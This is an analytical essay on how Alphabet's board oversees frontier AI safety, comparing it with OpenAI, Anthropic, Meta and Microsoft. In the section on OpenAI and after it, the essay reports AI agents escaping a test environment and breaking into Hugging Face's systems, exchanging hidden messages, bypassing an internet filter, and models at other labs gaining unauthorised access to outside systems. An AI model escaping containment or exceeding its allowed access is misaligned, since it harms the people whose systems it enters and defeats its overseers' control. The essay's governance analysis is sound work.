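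The better argument for expertise is that a director who doesn't know how a safety test can fail will struggle to question a manager who reports that the model passed. Investors who discussed the findings of Tufford and colleagues thought basic knowledge across the whole board might matter more than one specialist. They also suggested that the standard for a board should rise with how aggressively its company deploys AI. By that standard, Alphabet's directors should know more about AI safety than almost any other company's directors, but their published biographies don't show that they do.

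## Tracing a frontier-model decision towards the board

A director who knows how a safety test can fail still needs to hear about the test before the company releases the model. According to Google's documents, a forum inside Google DeepMind approves new Gemini models. Some of Alphabet's directors sit on a council that discusses the long-term future of AI, but it only gives advice. No public evidence has surfaced that the board ever approved, delayed or stopped a Gemini model, although it may have done so in private.

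### How Google DeepMind tests a model for danger

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the laboratory's policy for finding dangerous capabilities in its models and deciding what to do about them. Google DeepMind lists four versions, the first from May 2024 and the latest, version 3.1, from April 2026.

The policy centres on **critical capability levels**, the minimum capabilities at which a model without safeguards could open a path to severe harm. Google DeepMind has set these levels for three kinds of misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; and manipulation that could harm people on a large scale. It has set others for models that can speed up AI research, which could leave society less able to manage AI's risks. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for weapons, AI research and misalignment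 (a model acting against its developers' intentions), but not for cyberattacks.

Suppose again that a new Gemini model turns out to be good at breaking into hospital networks. Under the framework, it would go through five steps.

1. **Identify the risk.** Staff work out how a model could cause severe harm and write specific scenarios, which might include an attack on a hospital.
2. **Test the model's raw abilities.** "Early warning evaluations" measure how close the model is to a critical level. An alert threshold gives notice that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.
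3. **Add safeguards.** Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Others limit misuse, for instance by training the model to refuse dangerous requests.
4. **Test the safeguards.** For a model at a critical level, this step also draws on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. **Accept the risk or reject it.** The laboratory decides whether it can live with the danger that is left.

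The fifth step is the closest to the kind of decision a board makes. With version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) added a fuller account of risk assessment that includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability."

A new frontier model must go through a full assessment before its first release outside the company. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new abilities and the laboratory believes these could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Someone therefore has to judge whether each upgrade requires a new assessment.

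What the framework requires at the fifth step depends on what the company wants to do with the model.

| Decision | If the model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks | If it reaches a critical level for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Develop it further | Adequate security for the weights | Adequate security for the weights |
| Use it inside the company | Adequate security for the weights | The same, plus an acceptable remaining risk if the use is high-risk |
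| Release it | Adequate security and an acceptable remaining risk | Adequate security and an acceptable remaining risk |

Employees could therefore use the hospital-hacking model before anyone had judged its safeguards against misuse to be good enough. This is reasonable if the danger comes from outsiders, who don't have access yet, but less reassuring if an employee has bad intentions. The decision to allow internal use is also the one a director is most likely to miss, because it involves no launch event or press coverage.

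These rules cover models that already exist. The decision to train a new one comes earlier, when there is nothing to test, and directors probably consider it mainly as a question of spending. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, John Hennessy wrote about the board's oversight of long-term investment, including AI infrastructure. A board that approves data-centre spending has some control over how large the next model can be, but not over what the company does with it.

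### Judgements inside the framework

In the fifth step, Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Besides test results, it may consider what other public models can already do. Under the framework, if a competitor offers an equally capable model with few safeguards, releasing Gemini probably adds little risk.

This makes sense for a single release, because attackers gain little from a second tool that does the same job. But if every developer reasons this way, the most careless company sets the standard for the rest. The framework has a similar rule for security, which can count as adequate if it matches that of comparable models.

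Google DeepMind also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", and admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective, which is hard to avoid while the science is so young. Still, directors would normally consider how far a company should let its competitors' behaviour loosen its own standards, because that depends on how much risk the company is willing to take.

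Alphabet's board met eight times in 2025, so it can't study every version of Gemini, and trying to would amount to managing the company. Bank directors set limits on risk and expect to hear when managers exceed one, rather than approving each loan. Alphabet's board could similarly approve the framework and require managers to report whenever a model reaches a critical level or a release depends on the argument about competitors. Roger Ferguson and Martin Chávez, who both sit on the Risk Committee, would know this method from their careers in finance. The proxy statement's pages on risk oversight don't mention any such arrangement for AI.

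The rules for the five steps usually identify the decision-maker only as "we". A footnote is slightly more specific. It says an "appropriate governance function" may let a small group of trusted testers use a model without a full assessment, even if the model has reached a critical level, if that function finds the remaining risk acceptable. The footnote doesn't identify who performs this function, so it doesn't show who would be accountable for a mistake.

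Version 3.1 of the framework also added a separate section on governance, about a page long. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls that section "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". The analysis still considers version 3.1 an improvement overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and a stricter security standard.

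This is one analysis of a written policy, and it doesn't measure how well Alphabet's board does its job. But its criticism makes the board more important, because if outsiders can't check the laboratory's judgement, the directors are among the few people who could.

### The forum that approves releases

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, is more specific about who decides. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Products built on a model go through separate reviews, some by central risk experts and some by forums for particular kinds of application. A new Gemini model and a new feature in the Gemini app would therefore need different approvals.

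The same report describes the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025. Google's staff attacked the model to find its weaknesses, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access. Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode assessed it independently. Google considers these the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any of its models up to then. At launch, it published a report on how it had tested Gemini 3 against the critical levels and "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy".

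From the general description, "we" probably means the Launch Review forum. Google's account of the forum doesn't cover who its members are, who chairs it, whether the head of Google DeepMind can overrule it, or how often it has refused a release. A forum mostly of people who had spent a year building the model would be a much weaker check than one in which a safety specialist could block the launch.

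The table follows a new Gemini model from its first training run to the board.

| Stage | Who decides or advises | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to train | Not specified | None of the documents below |
| Testing, adding safeguards, accepting the risk | Google DeepMind ("we") | Risk rules of Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
| Early access for a few trusted testers | An "appropriate governance function" | The same rules |
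| Releasing the model | Launch Review forum | Google, February 2026 |
| Launching products that use it | Central risk reviews and several forums | Google, February 2026 |
| Advising on the long-term future of AI | AGI Futures Council | Google, February 2026 |
| Overseeing AI strategy and risk | Full board, with its committees | Alphabet, April 2026 |

The Launch Review forum is the last named body in this chain that can approve a model. The bodies in the final two rows advise or oversee, and neither has a stated vote on a release.

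### The council with directors on it

In its 2026 proxy statement, Alphabet reports that several internal committees oversee how it manages AI risk, with members from both Google's senior management and "our Board". The February report, which the proxy statement cites for details, describes a more modest arrangement. A shareholder who read only the proxy statement could easily conclude that directors help decide which models are safe.

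In its account of governance, Google identifies one body that includes members of Alphabet's board, the AGI Futures Council. The other members are senior Google managers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The council gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Its topics include spreading the benefits widely, priorities for technical safety and security, ambitious scientific projects, and national and international standards.

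Safety priorities are the topic closest to a release decision. The council might, for example, recommend stricter tests for cyberattacks. But Google describes the council as complementing the launch forums, so it evidently doesn't approve releases. It can't act for the board either, because under Delaware law only directors can sit on a committee that exercises the board's powers.

The council may still be valuable, because directors could learn more from an afternoon's discussion with the people planning for AGI than from a formal briefing. How much it helps oversight depends on which directors attend, and Google's description doesn't name them. Sundar Pichai and Sergey Brin are insiders who already follow this work, but attending would give Chávez or Frances Arnold, independent directors with some knowledge of machine learning, a regular view of the field.

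The board didn't mention the council in its reply to the 2026 shareholder proposal on AI oversight, where it would have been useful evidence. The sentence about internal committees comes from the reply to a different proposal, on AI-generated misinformation. Different people may have drafted the two replies, or the board may see the council as a place for discussion and not as part of its oversight.

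The reply on AI oversight describes another route, in which senior managers build the company's AI reviews into its wider risk management. That presumably feeds the yearly risk assessment that reaches the board. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 in November, so the assessment could easily reach directors months after a release.

Directors could also investigate a release afterwards. Alphabet keeps what it calls an "auditable system of record" for all its AI models, the applications that use them and the workflows that produce them. If directors doubted managers' account of a launch, they could ask the internal auditors to check it against the record. The proxy statement describes the record as a tool for safety and compliance and gives no example of a director using it.

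### The chief legal officer's route to the board

Bad news about a model can also reach the board without going through Pichai, via Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, whose teams handle responsible AI development. As of April 2026, he was also president of global affairs, which covers government relations, and secretary of Alphabet.

Walker co-chairs the Trust & Compliance Council, which supports the Risk Committee, and he may meet that committee in private. A company secretary normally organises the board's papers and minutes, so Walker probably has considerable influence over what directors read.

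This makes him the manager best placed to warn the independent directors about a dangerous model. He has a personal reason to do so, because Delaware's duty of oversight applies to officers too. But he is also responsible for Alphabet's legal defense and government relations. A lawyer who learns that Gemini can break into hospital computer systems may think first about who could later demand the test results as evidence, and may want few people to read them.

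### New leaders at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis. Nolan reported that the change followed model delays and a series of prominent departures. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years to start a company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% on the day of the announcement.

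Hassabis said he wanted to concentrate on the big picture, but not everyone accepted that as the full explanation for his move. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, described two competing explanations and also saw a shift of leadership from London to California.

Kavukcuoglu was leading the development of Gemini 4 when he took over as head of the laboratory. He therefore had to deliver the next model and was also responsible for the process that could hold it back. Many companies combine these roles, and a good manager can handle both. But the pressure to release is likely to be strong after a run of delays, which is when an independent check from above is most useful.

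Hassabis now works with Pichai on strategic and global questions about AI. As Alphabet's chief scientist, he could become an important adviser to the board, since few people know more about AI. Nothing public shows whether he briefs the directors.

At least one director, Brin, follows the work closely. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that before the reshuffle he had been working to "fire up staff", as he did after ChatGPT's launch in 2022. He may well hear about a problem with Gemini before any other director except Pichai. But a director who urges staff to work faster is poorly placed to judge whether the pace is safe, and the independent directors benefit from what Brin knows only if he tells them.

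### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

Later in August, news came out that Google was moving its AI Responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) gave early September as the date. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks. It also studies how people use chatbots and how the chatbots affect them psychologically, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian-language article that draws on reporting by Quartz.

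Several members of the team worried that the move would limit their independence and their access to the developers. DIGITIMES reported a further concern that the team would get worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported the same concerns. All three accounts may rely on the same original reporting, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

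Google explained that it wanted to unite its AI safety and responsibility teams so that they would have more influence over models and products. Helen King, the Google DeepMind vice president who leads the team, said its work would stay the same. According to Darth Sahara, she said the team would keep its access to Google DeepMind, its computing power and its headcount, and that publishing research would remain important.

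The worry about access is the more convincing of the two main objections. Testers need early versions of a model, and they often learn about problems from casual conversations with the engineers. King's promise of access is welcome, but it will be hard to keep if the laboratory is rushing to finish a model and the testers work for someone else.

It is less clear whether the move weakens the team's independence. Inside Google DeepMind, the team belonged to the organisation whose models it was testing. In global affairs, it is further from the developers but closer to the company's lobbyists, who might not welcome an alarming report in the week of a vote on AI regulation. The move fits fairly well with the EU's code of practice, which favours having at least one executive outside research and product development monitor the risks.

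The move could be an improvement for the board. Walker, who headed global affairs as of April 2026, has access to the Risk Committee. Under the new arrangement, a worrying result from a weapons test could go from the team to Walker and then to three independent directors without passing through the head of Google DeepMind or Pichai. But much would then depend on Walker. If he misjudged a warning, the team that found the danger, the compliance staff and the lawyers would all be working for him.

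The Risk Committee's responsibilities include meeting managers in private to evaluate "risk staffing and resources", according to the proxy statement. Moving 90 people who test for weapons risks is surely the kind of change the committee should discuss, but whether it did so is not public.

The February report also predates the move. Richardson and King (2026) announced the report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, when King was Google DeepMind's vice president for responsibility. The report's description of how launches work may therefore be partly out of date and is worth comparing with the next edition.

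### The end of the pledge on weapons and surveillance

Two decisions from early 2025 show how much an outsider can learn about the board's part in practice.

The first was a change of policy. In 2018 Google promised not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It dropped both pledges on 4 February 2025. The new AI Principles "emphasize bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative progress" (Google, 2025).

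Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the change in a Google post, *Responsible AI*. They argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. They also presented reviewing and updating such policies as normal practice.

There is a serious case for the change, since a complete ban would have kept Google from helping a democratic country defend itself, even against an aggressor using AI weapons. The new principles also kept a reference to international law and human rights. But a ban is much easier to check than a commitment to responsible development. Outsiders can sometimes find out whether a company has built a weapon, but people can keep arguing about whether it did so responsibly.

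This was one of the AI decisions that most clearly belonged to a board committee. In February 2025, the Audit and Compliance Committee's list of risks included civil and human rights, which stayed on it until October. A year earlier, Hennessy had described the principles as a standard, and managers were regularly reporting to directors on them.

The directors therefore probably knew about the change before it was in the news, and Pichai, at least, must have. But this doesn't show that the board made the decision. Nothing public shows whether the committee discussed the change beforehand, whether the board voted on it or whether any director objected. Neither Hassabis nor Manyika was a director.

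The board's later statements don't settle the matter. Hennessy left the principles out of his letter that spring. In its 2026 reply on misinformation, the board wrote that the principles "continue to guide" the company's vision of AI. Neither that reply nor the one on AI oversight mentions the abandoned pledges, so a shareholder who read only those pages would not know that the principles had changed. Google was more open in its February 2026 report, which attributes the update to a newer understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

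Although the committee's charter explicitly covered human rights, shareholders still cannot see its role in the decision. Adding AI to a charter would clarify who is responsible, but would not by itself show shareholders what the directors did.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

The second decision was to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google launched the model on 25 March 2025 and soon opened it to free users, but didn't publish a model card until about three weeks later. That first card was short, and fuller test results followed.

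Google called the first release "experimental". It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model was generally available. Critics replied that the model was public despite the label, because millions of people could use it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking transparency commitments it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google maintained that it was keeping those commitments.

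Version 2.0 of the framework, which applied at the time, required tests of how close a model was to a critical level, as AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) summarises. The framework itself listed Google's Trust & Compliance Council and two councils inside Google DeepMind as examples of bodies that could approve the response once a model reached an alert threshold.

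According to results Google later published, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level itself, so one of those councils should have reviewed a response plan. Google didn't disclose which council reviewed it, or when. If it was the Trust & Compliance Council, the news came within one step of a board committee, but if it was one of the laboratory's own councils, the news could have stopped several levels lower.

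Pichai, as chief executive, would have known about the launch. What the other nine directors knew is not public. A board would not normally be expected to set the publication date of a technical document. But an accusation that the company had broken a public promise on safety was a risk to its reputation, which was on the Audit and Compliance Committee's list of risks. The committee may have questioned managers closely about the accusation. Its minutes are confidential, so the lack of a public record doesn't show that it didn't.

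Google did better with Gemini 3, publishing its safety report at launch. A director may have demanded this after the criticism in the spring. Managers may equally have decided on it themselves, or wanted to prepare for California's SB 53, which became law two months before the launch. The law now requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information no later than the release. If Google repeated the delay with a model the law covers, it would face a legal risk, which clearly falls within the Risk Committee's remit.

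## Comparing Alphabet with other AI developers

No document Alphabet has published requires its managers to tell the board about a dangerous Gemini model before releasing it. Other AI developers have arranged their boards differently. Microsoft and Meta have written AI into the duties of board committees that also handle other subjects, and OpenAI has given a few directors the authority to hold back a model's release.

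### Five ways to organise a board

Any board can order its chief executive to stop a release. Board structures differ in how many directors follow AI closely and whether those directors learn about a problem early enough to act.

The simplest design is for the full board to oversee AI. Every director hears the same briefing and can relate it to the company's strategy and spending. The usual problem is that the agenda is crowded, so AI safety comes up only when somebody asks for it. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) describes how Lockheed Martin, the weapons maker, guards against this. Its full board keeps primary oversight of AI, while three committees each take a stated part, such as AI in accounting or AI in classified programmes. Wenger, who works for Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, considers Lockheed's disclosure exceptional.

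A board can also add AI to the charter of an existing committee. This takes little time or money, and shareholders know which directors to hold responsible. Microsoft did this with its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. According to Microsoft, the charter covers "privacy, digital safety, and responsible artificial intelligence", as well as environmental sustainability, competition law, trade and national security. A committee with so many subjects to cover could easily spend little time on AI each quarter.

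Alphabet has chosen a general risk committee, which can compare different dangers and take up hazards that nobody thought to list. The weakness of this approach, seen in Alphabet's charter, is that a manager first has to fit an AI problem into one of a few broad categories.

A specialised committee has more time for its subject, and the board can choose its members for their expertise. The bank Citigroup has a Technology Committee that reviews managers' policies on generative AI, although it also covers other technology. But other directors may stop paying attention, or the committee's existence may reassure people more than its work justifies. Boeing's safety committee, for example, did not prevent the door-plug accident. Committees for AI alone are rare, and Amazon's board opposed a shareholder proposal for one in 2024.

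The strongest design gives an oversight body the power to delay a model's release, so managers who want to launch the model must satisfy people who aren't responsible for launching it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the main example. This power is of little use if the members don't hear about a problem, and they may hesitate to use it if their only alternative to approving a launch is a public dispute with management.

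### What the developers have put in writing

The table compares Alphabet's Risk Committee with the nearest equivalents at four other developers. "None stated" means that the body's published description gives it no specific power over releases, although the full board could still intervene.

| Developer and body | Is AI named? | Members | Power over a release | Public account of its AI decisions |
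|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: Risk Committee | No | Three independent directors | None stated | None known |
| Microsoft: Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Yes, "responsible artificial intelligence" | Microsoft directors | None stated | None known |
| Meta: Audit & Privacy Committee | Yes, "generative AI" | At least three independent directors | None stated | None known |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Yes, safety and security of AI models | Directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | Can delay or halt it | Very little, mostly from court testimony |
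| Anthropic: board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, in its 2024 scaling policy | Directors, and trustees with no financial stake | Managers decided, but had to tell both bodies first | None known |

The wording on AI in Meta's board committee charters has become narrower. The *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) made a committee principally responsible for helping the board with "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation", among other subjects. The *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025), in force since June 2025, instead lists generative AI as one area of "product compliance", alongside cybersecurity and the well-being of young people. The old wording clearly covered alarming behavior by a model during training, before Meta had a product to sell, but the new wording may not.

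Meta also combined this work with the audit committee's, while Alphabet took compliance away from its audit committee less than five months later. Neither company has shown that its choice improved oversight of AI.

Meta's charter is much stricter on privacy. Every quarter, managers must brief the committee on material privacy risks and on Meta's compliance with a 2020 order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The committee also meets an outside assessor each quarter without managers present. Only a majority of the committee can remove the compliance officer responsible for the privacy programme. Committee members must be able to read and understand data protection policies.

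The charter has no comparable rules for AI. It doesn't say how often managers must report on generative AI, and it doesn't require any member to understand the technology. Although the charter mentions generative AI, it doesn't require Meta's directors to supervise it as closely as privacy.

Anthropic gives the power to elect a majority of its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who hold no shares in the company. The trustees don't approve individual models, but they can choose directors who will resist commercial pressure. No group of outsiders can choose such directors at Alphabet while its founders control the vote. However, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

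The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also gave the board a role. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model's capabilities allowed training and deployment to continue. If they decided to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so this may not describe its current procedure. Still, the 2024 version shows that a developer can promise to inform its board before a release without asking part-time directors to approve every model.

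### How OpenAI's committee got its power

OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee in 2024. Managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's first chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel.

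The committee's scope is broad. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee could halt a system that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction, or a chatbot so badly designed that it would harm people's mental health.

In October 2025 OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change subject to conditions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

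This condition may matter as much as the power to halt a release. If Alphabet's Risk Committee gained that power, its members would still owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. They would therefore have to justify a costly delay mainly by benefits such as avoiding lawsuits or keeping customers' trust.

The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board and covers safety practices across all of OpenAI. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the committee. He once led OpenAI's research on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. None of Alphabet's ten directors has a comparable background.

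Christiano will observe the company's board without a vote, and Kolter doesn't sit on it. Most of the Foundation's other directors serve on both boards, so they help run the company they are supposed to check. The agreements with the attorneys general required a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet that requirement.

### Has the power made a difference?

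The best evidence that the committee has delayed models comes from Kolter, who testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, the committee's requests for more information delayed a model. Kolter said management had not pushed back.

The testimony was sworn, but the witness had an interest in showing that his committee works. The models, the dates and the reasons for the delays are not public, but nothing comparable is known about any committee at Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta. The informal delays may be the more useful lesson for Alphabet, because a committee doesn't need a veto to ask for more data before a launch. Alphabet's Risk Committee already has full access to the company's records and employees, so it could do the same if it knew a launch was coming.

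OpenAI's earlier history is less encouraging. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Most employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, later said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. The board had full legal control of the company, but it lacked timely information and the support of the staff.

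Information was again the problem in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. That company was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the events before the attack:

- In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents, which were supposed to work separately, were exchanging messages.
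- On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these warnings. If nobody did, its authority to halt a release could not have prevented the damage, which happened during testing. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain also found no evidence that it had its own staff. Alphabet's Risk Committee could be in the same position, because Google DeepMind's rules let staff use some models inside the company before anyone assesses the safeguards against misuse.

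Naming AI in a charter doesn't prevent such incidents either. Meta's charter covers generative AI, but its models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, as did Anthropic's models.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI has since stopped some of its own work, but the public record is not enough to conclude that its board design succeeded.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in parts of its AI development, its first for safety reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had classed an unreleased model, Astra, as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that point. That commitment therefore explains much of the pause, regardless of who applied it. The Hugging Face incident had also just occurred, although OpenAI said the new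 safeguards were not a direct reaction to it.

OpenAI's second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

In its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI writes that "we" decided to pause. No public information shows whether the committee made that decision, approved it afterwards, or only heard about it. Google DeepMind also uses "we" for whoever accepts the risks of a Gemini model.

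OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September is a better test because it concerned a release. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traces the decision to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presents it as the company's own choice, made because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". No public evidence has surfaced that the committee ordered the delay or voted on it.

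The committee could still have influenced managers without acting. A manager who expects it to refuse a model has a reason to withdraw the model first, and this would look the same as a voluntary decision. But managers also had other reasons to be careful that September, including the Hugging Face attack. The two pauses and the shelved release therefore show that OpenAI can stop, but they reveal very little about what its directors contributed.

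OpenAI's researchers were apparently willing to raise concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, but that willingness may since have weakened. In October, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak up. They denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms. This is one side of a dispute, but fear among safety staff would weaken any of the five designs, because a committee can act only on what employees are prepared to report.

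In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sensibly proposed that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, OpenAI gets some credit for its pauses, but its committee can't yet get any for its part in them. Alphabet's board also gets none, because outsiders can't verify any action it has taken on a frontier model.

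### How common is committee oversight of AI?

Most large companies don't build frontier models, so their boards are an imperfect standard for Alphabet, but they show what investors are used to seeing. The figures below all come from company disclosures, and a board may oversee AI without disclosing it.

| Who counted | Companies | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass Lewis | S&P 100, 2025 proxy statements | Any board-level oversight of AI | 54% |
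| Glass Lewis | The same | Oversight by a specific committee | About 34% |
| ISS, another adviser to investors | More than 3,000 US companies | Some board-level oversight of AI | 245 companies, or about 8% |
| EY, an accounting firm | S&P 500, up to 29 July 2026 | A technology committee | 17% |

For the second row, Wenger reports that 63% of the companies that disclosed any AI oversight assigned it to a specific committee. Only 54% of the 100 companies disclosed any, so the 63% comes to about 34 companies. SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), in which a Canadian shareholder group asked investors to support that year's proposal on AI oversight at Alphabet, wrongly applies the 63% to the whole S&P 100. Another 20 or so companies disclosed that the full board oversees AI, and nearly half disclosed no board oversight of it.

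Alphabet therefore belongs to a sizeable minority of large companies that assign AI oversight mainly to the full board. The gap between 54% and 8% is probably due to company size, because ISS's sample, described by the Society for Corporate Governance (2026), includes thousands of smaller companies that use less AI or disclose less about it.

Technology committees have become more common since 2018, when 10% of S&P 500 boards had one. But EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) finds that most companies have instead widened the duties of an existing committee, usually the audit committee. Microsoft and Meta have done this. Alphabet, by contrast, moved duties out of its audit committee in 2025 and did not assign AI to either successor committee.

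Investors disagree on how boards should organize AI oversight. In a 2024 Glass Lewis survey, 49% of US investors wanted it written into a committee charter or similar document. Glass Lewis's own voting policy is more flexible and, according to Alliance Advisors, accepts oversight by the full board, particular directors, or a new or existing committee, as long as the company clearly discloses the board's role.

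### What experts have proposed

Specialists in AI governance recommended board risk committees before most developers had anything similar. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 of the survey's proposals, including one that every laboratory trying to build AGI should have a permanent board committee to oversee its risk management.

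That result is now mainly of historical interest. The experts answered before OpenAI set up its committee and Alphabet created the Risk Committee, so they could not draw on the experience of either. The survey also made it easy to agree with the proposal, because it didn't ask what it would cost or which other proposal to drop. The experts asked for a committee on risk, not one on AI, so Alphabet now has what they wanted under the survey's definition.

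In a separate 2023 paper, Schuett argued that AI developers need an internal audit team that checks risk management independently and keeps the board informed. Such a team would deal more directly with the problem at OpenAI, where staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Alphabet already has internal auditors, but its published documents describe a clearer role for them in cybersecurity than in AI safety tests.

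Newer guidance is more specific about AI. In its voluntary guide to managing AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that organisations "establish board committees for AI risk management", as SHARE points out. In December 2025, a committee that advises the SEC recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI. The EU also favours a board-level committee in its code of practice.

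None of this guidance is based on evidence that companies with such committees have fewer accidents. OpenAI has the most powerful board committee in the industry and also had one of the industry's worst security incidents. The incident doesn't show the committee failed, since OpenAI might have done worse without it, but it is a reason not to treat the design as proven.

### Should one committee be responsible for AI?

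Alphabet's board argues that responsibility for overseeing AI risk should stay with the full board and several committees, because AI is "fundamental" to the company's core operations and affects many kinds of risk, from competition to child safety. The board calls this arrangement flexible and nimble. SHARE replies that spreading the work this way "diffuses accountability".

The board has a point, because an Alphabet committee responsible for everything to do with AI would have to cover search, advertising, cloud computing, driverless cars and tens of billions of dollars in data centres. It would in effect be a smaller second board. Directors who weren't on it would know less about the company's most important business, and Frances Arnold's knowledge of biology or John Hennessy's of chips might go unused. All ten directors should surely decide how much to spend on AI.

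AI's importance alone is a poor reason for a board to do without an AI committee. Money is central to every company, yet listed companies have audit committees. The full board sets the budget, while a few independent directors check the accounts, question the auditors and hear complaints. The other directors still share responsibility for the company's finances.

The same division would work for AI. All ten directors could remain responsible for strategy and investment, while a committee monitored two narrower questions: whether new models are dangerous and whether managers are keeping their safety promises. Independence from the founders and the chief executive is also most valuable on the committee's questions.

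When directors share responsibility for AI risk, each can reasonably assume that someone else has read the test results. Suppose Google DeepMind found that a new Gemini model could help attackers shut down hospitals, and no director heard about it. Shareholders could not easily say which director should have asked. If one committee were responsible, they could at least ask its chair about the failure at the next annual meeting.

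Lockheed Martin's board keeps primary responsibility but avoids much of this problem by stating which committee handles which part. Alphabet has partly done this in its replies to shareholders, but not in its charters. The case for a single committee is therefore strong only for the safety of frontier models, and that doesn't require a separate AI committee. The existing Risk Committee could oversee it if it had another member who understood the technology.

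The committee's working rules would matter more than its name. Meta's privacy rules could serve as a model: they require a quarterly briefing, a private meeting with an outside assessor, and a compliance officer whom managers can't dismiss on their own. Under similar rules, Alphabet's Risk Committee could hear directly from an independent tester of Gemini and have to approve any removal of the head of safety testing. Meta's board accepted its rules under a regulator's order, OpenAI's committee kept its authority as a condition of the company's restructuring, and Alphabet created the Risk Committee to settle a lawsuit. Alphabet's board is therefore unlikely to adopt rules this strict without outside pressure.

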